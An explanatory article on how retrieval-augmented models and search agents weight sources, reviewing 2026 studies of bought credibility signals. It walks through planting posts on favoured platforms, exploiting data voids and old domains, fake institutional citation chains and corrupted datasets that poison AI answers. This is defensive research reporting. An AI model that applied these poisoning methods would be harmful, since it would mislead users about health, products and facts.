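# How retrieval-augmented models should weight sources whose credibility signals can be bought

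## What does it mean for a model to weight its sources?

A retrieval-augmented model is a language model that answers using documents that it fetches in response to a question or receives in a stream. This lets the model use material that is newer or more specialised than its training data, but it also makes the answer depend on whoever wrote that material. Weighting sources means letting some influence the answer more than others. Every such system does this, even if nobody designed it to, because a page that the search engine leaves out has a weight of zero. Choosing good weights is hard on the open web, where links, reviews and press coverage are for sale and one paying party can publish through many sites that look unrelated.

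In a hypothetical case, a user asks whether a certain supplement is safe to take with blood thinners. The system retrieves nine pages. The answer is yes on seven and no on two. The user sees a fluent paragraph with a few links under it and isn't told who wrote or paid for the nine pages.

### From question to answer

In its simplest form the machinery has three parts. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, define them as a database D, a retriever R and a language model G. Given a question q, the retriever picks the K documents most similar to q, and the model writes an answer from the question and those documents:

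answer = G(q, R(q, D))

Similarity here usually means closeness between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts on the same subject near each other. The formula has no term for the author, so a hospital pharmacist's page about the supplement and the seller's page will get nearly the same score if they cover the same topics.

Commercial chatbots add steps, which *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traced in conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The first step is a choice between searching and answering from training alone, and models differ widely on it. Given the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched the web on 140 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825.

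If the system does search, it first rewrites the question. In the donated conversations, the average number of queries per prompt ranged from 1.8 on Claude to 4.6 on Grok. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded the queries behind several versions of ChatGPT. In the recorded runs, the 5.3 and 5.5 Instant versions never sent the user's exact wording to the search engine. When the question was in Chinese, roughly two thirds of the runs on those versions searched only in English. Some sources therefore drop out before any ranking begins, because a query about bleeding risk will reach different pages from a query about the supplement's benefits.

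The search engine then returns a ranked list, and Amani and colleagues counted from 14 pages per prompt on DeepSeek to 43 on ChatGPT. The sites also differ by platform, with Reddit and YouTube dominating the results on ChatGPT and Grok but absent from Claude's. Even on one platform, the list changes when a question is repeated. When Jiang and colleagues put each question to ChatGPT 5.5 Instant twenty times, about 45% of the pages it retrieved for a question appeared in only one run.

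Last, the model reads the pages it has and writes an answer. ChatGPT 5.5 Instant drew on about 23 main candidate pages per answer and cited between six and seven. But citations are a poor record of which pages influenced an answer. In the conversations and follow-up experiments of Amani and colleagues, between 14% and 53% of the claims in answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were supported only by pages that the search returned but the answer did not cite. They tested whether a page's text supports the claim, so some of those claims may have come from training instead. Even so, a page can probably influence an answer that doesn't cite it.

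### Where a source gains or loses weight

A designer who wants to favour reliable sources can intervene at several points in this chain, including the ranking. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies each document's similarity by a weight for its type of source: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government pages, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. A blog post with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.45 and falls below a government page with a similarity of 0.6, which scores 0.54. In a small test with 120 health documents and ten queries, the share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The share of planted misleading documents fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, and it rose on two of the queries. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon set the weights by hand, and they point out that an adversary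 can escape the penalty by obtaining a better label for a misleading document.

Filtering is a blunt form of weighting in which the system drops documents from disreputable sources before the model sees them. This is safe only if the system never needs those documents, but sometimes it does, because a model may have to see a misleading claim next to its rebuttal to recognise it as misleading.

The model also weights sources as it reads. By default, its training determines how much influence each passage has. A designer can add a general instruction. The default prompt in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a test of search agents, includes an instruction to cross-check information from "credible and diverse sources", but the model has to decide which sources those are. The designer can also attach a description of the publisher to each passage.

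*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu et al., 2025) compared these ways of using source credibility on 611 claims for which a web search had returned both supporting and refuting pages. The publisher ratings came from a media-rating site. With no information about sources, the model LLaMA-3.1 was 71.4% accurate. Filtering by credibility left accuracy almost unchanged at 71.5%. Adding credibility to the ranking score lowered it to 67.8%, which the researchers attributed partly to credible publishers not always having the most relevant page. Putting a description of the source beside each passage raised accuracy slightly, to 73.2%. Asking the model to reason step by step raised it more, to 77.6% without the descriptions and 78.1% with them.

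The remaining option is to take the weighing out of the model's hands. Hwang and colleagues have the model answer the question once per source, using only that source's documents. A separate program then adds up the weights of the sources behind each candidate answer and returns the answer with the largest total. With v for a source's weight, the rule is:

total for an answer = sum of v over the sources that gave it

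This method is attractive because anyone can inspect the weights. If they are all equal, it is a majority vote, and the answer to the supplement question is yes, by seven pages to two. For no to win, the average weight of the two no pages would have to be more than three and a half times that of the seven yes pages.

Plain majority votes do badly when the pages conflict. In the comparison by Ge and colleagues, a majority vote over passages scored about 46 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure that gives both answers equal importance, while LLaMA-3.1 scored 66 by simply reading the passages. The vote's accuracy, between 79.5% and 79.9%, was among the highest of the methods compared, but always answering no would have scored 79.5%, because no was the right answer for 486 of the 611 claims.

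### What a weight should measure

A number such as 0.9 in a ranking formula is only a dial setting. Probability theory gives weights a meaning, through a rule that Turing, in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a wartime manuscript that reached print only decades later, called the factor principle. Most people know it as Bayes' rule. It is simplest in terms of odds. If a claim has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

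odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives "Bayes factor" as another name for it.

In Turing's own example, we want to know whether a man died of heart failure. Suppose one man in five dies of it, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. Suppose also that two thirds of men who die of heart failure die in bed, compared with a quarter of other men. (Turing calls the figures "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate".) We learn that this man died in bed. The likelihood ratio is 2/3 divided by 1/4, or 8/3, so the odds rise from 1/4 to 2/3, a probability of 40%. We then learn that his father died of heart failure, which has a ratio of 2.4, and that his bedroom was on the ground floor, which has a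 ratio of 10. Multiplying the prior odds by all three ratios gives 1/4 × 8/3 × 2.4 × 10 = 16, or odds of 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure.

Adding many pieces of evidence is easier than multiplying them, so Turing took logarithms. This gives a log-odds scale, where zero means even chances and each unit is a tenth of a power of ten. The three facts score 4.3, 3.8 and 10 on it, and the prior odds score −6, for a total of about 12. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer, recommends the scale mainly because it makes the strength of a piece of evidence easy to grasp.

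The same rule applies to a source's report. Its likelihood ratio is the probability that the page would report "safe" if the supplement is safe, divided by the probability that it would report "safe" if the supplement is dangerous. The ratio does not directly depend on how professional the page looks or how much its author knows. If a seller would have published "safe" in either case, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the page should not change the answer.

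Evidence from separate reports can be added up only if the reports are conditionally independent, meaning that once the truth is known, learning one report does not change the probability of another. Turing states this condition for the dead man. If we already knew that he died of heart failure, learning that he slept on the ground floor would not make it any more likely that he died in bed. The same must hold if we knew that he died of something else.

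Independent sources can still agree often. Two competent pharmacists will usually give the same answer because they are looking at the same drug. Sources are not independent when they have a reason to agree that would operate even if both were wrong. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, give the example of several doctors who diagnose the same patient and who all attended the same poor medical course. Each diagnosis is still some evidence, but together they provide less than the same number of diagnoses from doctors who trained separately. In the extreme case, a page merely copies another and adds no evidence, but a program that sums log-odds page by page will still count it in full.

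### Three kinds of bad source

How much protection a weighting scheme gives depends on why a source is wrong.

A careless source makes mistakes but has nothing to gain from them. Its author might confuse two supplements or misremember a dose. Different careless authors also tend to err on different questions. Checking a source's track record and comparing it with other sources therefore both work well. Truth discovery methods combine these two checks. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes them as a loop in which the program estimates the true answers, scores each source by how well it matches those estimates, gives the better sources more weight, and estimates again.

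In their illustration, three sources give the birthplaces of six politicians. For Barack Obama, two sources say Kenya and one says Hawaii, so a majority vote returns Kenya. But on the four other politicians for whom there is a majority answer, the Hawaii source matches it every time, while one of the other sources matches it three times and the other only once. If a method increases a source's weight steeply enough with its accuracy, the Hawaii source outvotes the other two without a human having to look anything up.

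A source with a stake in what readers believe misleads them deliberately, and only where it benefits from doing so. Madsen and colleagues distinguish expertise, the capacity to give accurate information, from trustworthiness, the intention to give it. Their example is a carpenter who knows wood well but has a surplus to sell. The supplement's seller may likewise know the pharmacology better than most people. A good track record is weak protection against such sources, because a source can benefit from building a reputation with accurate reports and then using it to mislead, as Sobel (1985) showed in *A Theory of Credibility*.

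Suppose the seller's site carries 200 articles, of which 199 are accurate and the false one is about blood thinners. A program that keeps a single reliability score per source will give the site 99.5%. If it applies that score to the page on blood thinners, it will multiply the odds that the page's claim is true by 199, when the right factor is 1. Comparison with other sources still helps if independent pages address the same question, because a seller who is alone in answering yes will stand out.

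The third possibility is that one payer is behind many sources, which removes that remaining check. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) describes this problem in peer-to-peer networks, where computers guard against faulty or hostile members by relying on several of them at once. One party that presents many identities can control a large share of the network and defeat this redundancy. Douceur also showed that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions. On the web, the payer doesn't need to invent identities, because it can pay real bloggers with real histories. Their reports then share a cause unrelated to the truth, so they are not conditionally independent, and this may not show in the wording of any single page.

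Truth discovery can even make matters worse. Suppose one party pays three out of five sources. With equal starting weights, those three win the first vote on every question where they coordinate. The scoring step then marks the two honest sources down for disagreeing, which reduces their weight in the next round. The same process that recovered the correct answer, Hawaii, despite a majority of careless sources now reinforces the answer the party paid for.

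A natural repair is to require agreement between people who normally disagree. The social network X does this in Community Notes, where volunteers write notes correcting posts and other users rate the notes. A note needs support from raters with different perspectives, not just a simple majority. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) tests the core of that system on past data. Coordinated raters could have lifted up to 10.7% of the lower-quality notes over the threshold, using fewer than ten ratings per note. Some "not helpful" ratings could even raise a note's score. X has since deployed countermeasures.

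## Which credibility signals are for sale, and does buying them change AI answers?

Companies that want AI tools to mention them can pay for help from a trade that calls itself generative engine optimization (GEO), after search engine optimization. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, found 13 providers, with entry prices from $29 to $2,500 a month in the English-language market and from $280 a year to $1,130 a month in China. Much of the work is unobjectionable, such as tracking what chatbots say about a brand or rewriting the client's own pages. But some providers also place material on other people's sites, where it looks like independent opinion.

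Experiments published in 2026 show that placed material reaches AI answers, and does so easily when little else exists on the subject. On subjects with more coverage, the results vary widely with the model and the page that carries the material.

### What buyers can get

Search engines have long counted links, on the theory that a site owner who links to a page thinks it worth visiting. An old domain, or web address, suggests that the site's owner has kept it going and has a reputation to lose. But site owners sell links, and anyone who buys an old domain gets both its age and the links it earned under its previous owner. There is no standard price, but *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) points out that established domains are scarcer and more expensive than new ones.

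Press coverage suggests that an editor with no stake in a company judged its news worth printing. A sponsored article or a republished press release appears at the publication's web address without that judgment. A "sponsored" label helps a model only if it remains in the text the model receives. One Chinese provider in the survey by Liu and colleagues advertised placement on Sohu, NetEase, Toutiao and other portals, with prices starting at $700 a quarter.

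Reviews report customers' experiences, and follower counts show how many people chose to follow someone. The best-measured price for a review comes from a market where the customers are AI agents. ERC-8004, a protocol in use on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026, lets software agents register an identity and rate one another. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected the protocol's records from three blockchains up to May 13, 2026, and found that submitting a rating cost a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on BNB Smart Chain and Base. According to the summary of these results in *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), a single top rating is enough to lift the median rated agent's score above 90.

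The protocol forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another account. Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as coordinated. They looked for reviewers whose accounts got their first funds from the same place, so the evidence is circumstantial. If the flags are right, removing those reviewers would leave 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base with no valid rating. These figures don't measure how often an agent has hired a worse supplier because of a bought rating.

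A verification badge suggests that an account belongs to the person or organisation it names, but it doesn't show that what the account posts is accurate. On X, the blue check mark has come with a paid subscription since 2022. Some platforms still check identities, but a verified person can publish on behalf of a paying client.

A forum account's history suggests that a real person has taken part in the community for some time, and some platforms require such a history before a user can post. Reddit requires karma, the points users earn when others vote for their contributions. Toutiao, a Chinese news platform, requires at least 1,000 followers and a record of being read, so Liu and colleagues couldn't publish there from new accounts. But a GEO vendor they paid $14 published four articles there within half an hour, using older accounts whose earlier posts were about unrelated lines of business.

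Finally, a "best of" list suggests that somebody compared the alternatives, but a company can put itself first in such a list just by writing a page on its own site. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki and Noguchi, 2026) puts self-owned sites in the same low-barrier class as social platforms, because their owners can publish whatever they like. A model that copies the ranking without checking who owns the site will treat the company's advertising as if it were a real comparison.

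A credibility signal can still be useful when it's for sale, since reliable sources may be more willing to pay for it. For AI answers, the more immediate question is whether the tools pick up content that buyers pay to place.

### Getting into the citations

Liu and colleagues put 120 questions to each of ten AI search tools in March 2026 and collected 17,211 citations. Each tool's 20 most-cited domains accounted for between 20.5% (DeepSeek) and 70.8% (Baidu's Wenxin) of its citations. On average, 8.2 of a tool's top ten domains let ordinary users publish. The researchers then tried to open accounts and post on 22 such platforms, and found low or medium barriers to both on 15 of them.

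A tool may cite a domain often for reasons that have little to do with reliability. Sites owned by Baidu received 24.4% of Wenxin's citations, 13.7 times their share of the other tools' citations.

To test whether AI tools would cite new posts, the researchers wrote articles on three subjects: an invented concept, an opinion on a topic that people already discuss, and an invented product. They published one article per subject on each of nine platforms that the tools often cite. Within seven days, eight of the ten tools had cited articles about the invented concept, including ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity. Only three tools cited the opinion articles, and three cited the product articles. DeepSeek cited none of the articles.

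Of all 1,004 answers, 17.5% cited a planted article, but only 7.5% repeated any of the distinctive phrases and figures that the researchers had inserted as tracers.

Existing coverage probably helped protect the tools on the opinion topic, although the subjects differed in other ways too. The weak result for the invented product looks less typical. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with ten more invented subjects, including products, foods and places, and planted only three posts per subject. Posts about nine of them reached at least one tool. Of 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a planted post and 28.8% repeated a tracer.

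The choice of platform mattered more than the number of posts. In all five paired comparisons on obscure places, the article on a platform the tools favoured appeared before its twin on a less favoured one. The best of the less favoured platforms needed 20 posts to get noticed, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog drew no citations in a week. More posts did help on a favoured platform, but with diminishing returns. On Sohu, one article on a subject drew 24 citations, while 20 articles on another subject drew 128.

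The researchers tested the commercial route by paying the vendor $14 to promote an imaging technique that doesn't exist. They paid at 18:16, and by 18:44 the vendor had published 13 posts on five platforms. At 19:44 Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, cited one of the posts and repeated invented details from it. The test shows that bought posts can influence a chatbot's answer, but it provides little evidence of how often they do, because it covers one purchase and one answer on a subject nobody else had written about.

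### Data voids

An invented technique is an extreme case of a data void, a search topic on which so little has been published that a few new pages dominate the results. Voids also arise without anyone inventing a subject. News can break faster than reporters can cover it. People keep searching for some old terms after others have stopped writing about them. Searching for a familiar idea in unusual words can bring up different pages. Reputable publishers have never thought to address some conspiratorial questions.

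Guerra and colleagues built 56 voids of these kinds, following a classification that Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd developed for search engines. For each void they published one page of harmless invented claims, such as a safety study explaining why small aircraft are always red. After 25 days they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim three times, in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. Of the 504 answers, 156 (31%) cited the page, used its content or listed it as a source.

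The hosting domain made a large difference. Pages on a domain that was more than six years old and already had links succeeded in 56% of answers. Pages on new domains succeeded in 29% if the researchers had submitted them to Google by hand, and never if they hadn't. Because the old domain had several advantages at once, these figures can't show how much its age or its links contributed. They are also averages across tools, and an established domain may help a lot against one tool and not at all against another. On Gemini, the success rate was 14% for the submitted new domains and 78% for the old one. On ChatGPT, it was 43% for the new domains and 38% for the old one.

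By comparison, the writing on the page hardly mattered. Pages with statistics, citations, technical terms, a summary and safety advice did no better than pages without them. The results rule out a doubling of the odds, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

Two qualifications apply to the 31% figure. First, of the 149 answers that cited or used the planted content, 40 included a caution, for instance that the claim was unconfirmed, so about 22% of all answers passed on invented content with no warning. Sceptical users got cautions in 41% of the affected answers, compared with 16% for neutral users. Second, every prompt contained the invented term or claim. An attacker would first have to get people to ask about it, perhaps through a forum post or a rumour. A parent who asks which supplements are safe for children will not bring up content planted about one made-up brand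 name.

Data voids are also central to a dispute over why AI tools sometimes cite websites linked to the Kremlin. One explanation is that propagandists have published so many pages that the tools can hardly avoid them. Alyukov and colleagues, cited by Guerra and colleagues, instead attribute the citations to data voids: the tools fall back on such sites when reputable ones have published little on the question.

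The two explanations call for different remedies. If volume is the cause, the tools need to recognise networks of sites and discount them. If voids are the cause, reputable publishers could fix much of the problem by covering neglected questions, and the tools could warn users when they find only one obscure source. The planting experiments fit the second explanation better, because a single page was often enough where nothing competed with it, and additional articles had less and less effect. However, neither experiment was on the scale of a state network, and Guerra and colleagues leave open how much harder the same deception would be on a well-covered subject.

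Both explanations can be true, since a network can fill voids deliberately by searching for them or accidentally by publishing on everything. The resulting citations look the same, so evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere. It is easier to find in the Doppelganger operation, which Mochizuki and Noguchi describe from reports by the research group EU DisinfoLab. Its operators built more than 700 fake news sites that copied the designs of real outlets. Besides adding pages, they were imitating a credibility signal, the look of a known publisher.

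### Subjects that already have plenty of pages

A new page on a well-covered subject has to compete with many older ones. An attacker can avoid that competition by adding text to a page that AI tools already use. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested this on agents that run many searches and then write a long report.

The researchers asked three open-source agents 176 questions in 11 groups, such as how to cancel a cable subscription and where to eat Mexican food near Austin. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from platforms where users write the content, mainly Reddit. The same threads kept turning up for different questions in a group. To avoid putting anything false online, the researchers intercepted the search results before they reached the agent. They added about 13 words to the summary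 of one of these user-written pages, recommending an invented product or business.

The agents retrieved the altered page in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the agent. When they did, their reports named the invented entity 38% to 51% of the time, or in 22% to 37% of all runs. Surrounding the added text with more content only partly reduced the effect. In a second test, the agents read whole Reddit threads, three of them altered for each group, and the added text made up at most 4% of what they retrieved. Their reports still named the entity in 18% to 31% of all runs.

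Recommendation rates also varied by subject. When the altered text reached the agents, they recommended an invented alternative to a roadside-assistance club in 45% to 100% of reports, and an invented cryptocurrency investment in 0% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models are more cautious about unknown cryptocurrencies.

The results for supplements show how closely this problem is tied to data voids. In the main experiment, questions about supplements for weight loss and muscle gain almost never brought up the altered page, because few forum threads recurred in the results. For weight loss, sites like those of health authorities seem to have displaced these threads. The researchers then took 460 questions from online supplement communities, all about compounds with little or no authoritative evidence behind them. With these questions, the altered text reached the agent in 21.5%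 of runs, and 10% of all reports recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so the percentages may not carry over to current products. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, with one to three of the ten search results replaced by fabricated ones. An attack counted as successful only if the answer recommended the attacker's product. Success rates varied widely by model, from 0.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.8% on GPT-5.4-mini to 31.4% on Gemini 3 Flash.

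The kind of fabrication also mattered. Instructions hidden in a page's code worked in 0.3% of cases on average. A single page posing as an institution worked in 14.2%, and several seemingly independent pages that agreed worked in 24.8%. A chain in which a review cited the institution and a forum post cited both worked most often, in 37.2%. These rates assume that the attacker's pages have already reached the top of the search results, which is the harder step. Zhang and colleagues note that the difficulty of getting pages retrieved sustains a search optimization industry worth more than $80 billion a year.

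Claude's perfect score may partly reflect a tendency to reject unfamiliar names, which would also hurt honest newcomers. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues asked the models about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real open-source agent program, and left the search results unaltered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 denied in eight of ten cases that OpenClaw or a suitable add-on existed. GPT-5.4-mini gave sensible answers to all ten, but it recommended the fake add-on every time when the researchers planted fabricated pages.

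Even before any attack, some models cite sites where anyone can publish more often than others do. Mochizuki and Noguchi collected 3,861 answers about American and Japanese political parties from three search-enabled models and sorted the citations by how hard it is to publish on the cited site. GPT-5 almost never cited sites where anyone can publish, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 12.9% of its citations on American parties and 17.2% on Japanese ones. The Cornell Tech group found a similar gap between the companies' deep-research products, where user-written pages made up 0.4% of OpenAI's citations and 12.1% of Google's. These rates may understate the models' exposure to such pages, because pages that an answer doesn't cite can probably still influence it.

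The mix of sources also varied by party. The governing Republican Party's own sites supplied 10.3% of GPT-5's citations about it, compared with 86.8% for the other American parties. Mochizuki and Noguchi conclude that ruling parties are more exposed to planted content. But three of the four other parties are small and get much less news coverage, so party size may explain as much of the difference as being in power does. Telling the model that the user was conservative, progressive or new to politics barely changed the mix of sources.

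### Poisoned datasets

Agents that do research also retrieve data, and a dataset gains credibility from the repository that hosts it. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested whether this trust is deserved. They took real datasets on five subjects, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and made corrupted versions with misleading descriptions. They put these in private repositories disguised as public ones on GitHub, Hugging Face, Kaggle and the Open Science Framework. Then, without mentioning any dataset, they asked three agents to research the subjects. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro).

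The agents retrieved the corrupted data in 84.22% of 450 runs. In 49.56%, the final report presented the false findings with no caveat, which the researchers counted as a full success for the attack. The agents noticed the manipulation in only 6%. The attack fully succeeded in 31.3% of Codex's runs, compared with 55.3% for Claude Code and 62.0% for Gemini CLI. Data doctored to refute a hypothesis worked about as well as data doctored to exaggerate it.

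The agents sometimes added credibility signals themselves. One report called a corrupted dataset a pre-registered study, meaning that the researchers had published their plan in advance, although the dataset's description contained no such claim. In other runs, an agent found both the genuine and corrupted versions, criticised the methods behind the genuine one, and accepted the corrupted one.

In a second round of 450 runs, Gyevnár and colleagues told some agents to audit where the data came from before using it. These agents looked for papers that cited the dataset, checked social markers such as downloads, compared the dataset with related ones and searched for statistical anomalies. Full success fell to zero, but they still used the corrupted data in 40% of audited runs. The best predictors of a high-risk verdict were conflicts with other datasets and odd statistics, such as impossible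 values. Both come from the data itself, so an attacker can't remove them just by buying downloads or upvotes.

### How platforms have responded

The platforms that host posts have the first chance to block planted material, but many do little checking. Of the 22 that Liu and colleagues tested, 18 published posts within minutes or without visible review. Reddit was among the strictest, because its communities delete a lot of material. After press coverage of an early version of the Cornell Tech study, moderators of supplement forums on Reddit said that people were already trying to plant recommendations there, and at least one forum changed its moderation rules. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how long planted comments survive moderation.

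Deleting a post does not immediately remove it from AI answers. After 11 days, Liu and colleagues deleted all the articles from their first experiment, then continued asking questions for four more days. Citations fell, but Doubao kept citing the deleted articles about the made-up concept until the end of the test, perhaps from stored copies.

AI companies can also exclude sites where anyone can post. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight such platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, for one of their agents. The agent retrieved 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and an automatic quality score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers still consider this a real loss, arguing that such scores barely reflect the first-hand experience found in forums. They may be right, but their measurements show only a small drop. The larger weakness of a blocklist is that it doesn't exclude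 sponsored articles on news portals or old domains under new owners.

Targeting the sellers is even harder, because a cited page rarely shows who paid for it. Liu and colleagues suggest looking for accounts that suddenly change subject, near-identical posts on several platforms, and posts that appear within minutes of each other. They have not tested how many paid campaigns these checks would catch or how many honest authors the checks would flag by mistake.

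## Which credibility signals do language models respond to?

When a model reads several search results, it may give one page more weight than its content deserves because of its publisher's name, follower count or statistics. To measure this, researchers keep the content fixed and change only what surrounds it, so that the content can't explain any consistent change in the answer.

Experiments from 2026 show that models often respond strongly to credibility signals, including some that any author can write. They also show that a model may identify the more reliable source when asked, but not use that information when it answers a question.

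### Famous names and follower counts

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models from six companies pairs of news articles with the same meaning but different outlets' names, and asked which article had the higher journalistic standards. A model that judged only the text would favour no outlet. Some small models came close to that, but larger ones such as GPT-4.1-Mini had strong preferences. Models with strong preferences tended to rank the outlets similarly.

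Some of these preferences make sense. When the task was to choose papers for a seminar, the *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons on health papers and 19% on computer vision papers. Others depend on how a name is written. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given the full name but 53% when given the handle @apfactcheck. Models recognised a source's other names best when those names looked like the original, so Khan and colleagues warn that impersonators could benefit.

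The researchers also replaced the names with a single credential. Models most clearly favoured sources with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. Follower counts had no consistent effect. Some models preferred sources with fewer followers, and GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to do so when asked directly but leaned towards more followers when choosing between articles. The effect of a source's age depended on the phrasing, because models often treated "K years old" and "established in year Y" as different levels of prestige.

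Khan and colleagues also tested whether names matter for real news, using 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that collects left, centre and right-leaning coverage of the same story. Swapping the outlets' names between articles noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and would choose a right-leaning article if it carried the name of one of those outlets. Telling a model not to favour any outlet had little effect and sometimes made the preference stronger.

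Instructions worked better when they named something to look for, which suggests that it is easier to add a criterion through a prompt than to remove one. In a test with Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to prioritise price. Without guidance, the model tended to choose sellers with high ratings, which sellers can buy.

### Types of source, and the effect of repetition

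Real outlets come with reputations that a model has absorbed in training. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, avoided this by inventing both the sources and the facts. They showed 13 open-weight models 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and organisations. The tables in a pair disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to say which value was right. The researchers measured how far the source labels moved its answer:

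preference for a source = probability of its answer with the labels − probability of the same answer without them

All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one marked "No source available", even when the source was an unknown social media account. Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Academic titles, gender and age had only weak effects.

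The models also tended to side with newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers. This seems to conflict with the mixed results for followers in the study by Khan and colleagues. Some of the same models appear in both studies, so much of the difference is probably due to the task, since choosing between two facts is different from judging journalistic standards. Bought followers may therefore help a source on some questions but not others.

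Repetition could reverse the models' preference for a government source over social media. Schuster and colleagues set a government table against a conflicting table from social media. Showing the social media table twice under the same account name shifted the average preference toward it by 30.0 points, and showing it twice under two different names shifted it by 33.9 points. In both cases, all the models then preferred the social media answer. Putting both names above a single copy of the table shifted the preference by only 6.2 points, and the government answer kept its lead. The models were responding mainly to the repeated text, and much less to the second name.

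This effect may be weaker in agents that search and write full answers. When Chen and colleagues tested search agents, attacks succeeded more often as the number of distinct supporting sources rose, but repeating one source made no difference. The models in the Schuster study had to choose an option without reasoning first.

Schuster and colleagues prompted the models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition, which reduced the bias but usually didn't restore the original ranking. They got better results by fine-tuning the small model Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer whether or not a table was repeated, and also prompting it to consider credibility. When a table from a government source conflicted with an unattributed one, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. The training preserves whatever ranking the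 model started with, so it doesn't help if that ranking is wrong. The researchers note that lobbyists can capture institutions.

### Statistics that cannot be true

Statistics can make a source look rigorous even if it has no famous name. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models check those statistics. Six models read a workplace chat in which four sources estimated customer retention, advertising returns or the prevalence of a disease. The researchers varied whether one source, an analyst, made a bare claim, described a sound method, or added statistics that were either valid or impossible.

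They measured the analyst's influence with a Source Preference Index:

index = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

The index is 0 if the model follows the others and 1 if it follows the analyst. In one trial, the analyst put customer retention at 49%, while the others averaged about 82%. The analyst gave a 95% confidence interval from 48.97% to 49.03%, but with the study's sample of 2,400 it should have been about four percentage points wide. Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning included the phrase "something seems off", and its final estimate was 52–55%. With the midpoint of that range, the index is (53.5 − 82) / (49 − 82), or 0.86.

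When the analyst was alone in disagreeing, describing a sound method had a large effect, and valid statistics increased it further. Impossible statistics produced about 74% of that further increase:

(index with impossible statistics − index with method alone) / (index with valid statistics − index with method alone) ≈ 0.74

A careful reader would give impossible statistics no credit, and might trust the analyst less for using them. Not all technical language influenced the models, however. Jargon from an unrelated method had about as little effect as a bare claim.

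Pradhan and Goley argue that the models can spot the errors but don't use this ability when they combine sources. The evidence for this is good in the case of customer retention. All six models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time when asked to review the claim by itself, while in the chats about retention, Sonnet questioned it in 29.4% of trials and still endorsed the analyst in about half of those. But no model identified the error in the advertising statistics more than 23% of the time, so the models may have lacked the skill to spot that one.

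The researchers then tried to prompt the ability back into use. Telling models to evaluate all sources critically had no meaningful effect. The most specific prompt was an "oracle" checklist that named the exact checks to make, such as whether a confidence interval was too narrow. A real designer couldn't write this prompt without knowing the error in advance. These are the index values before and after the checklist:

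| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |
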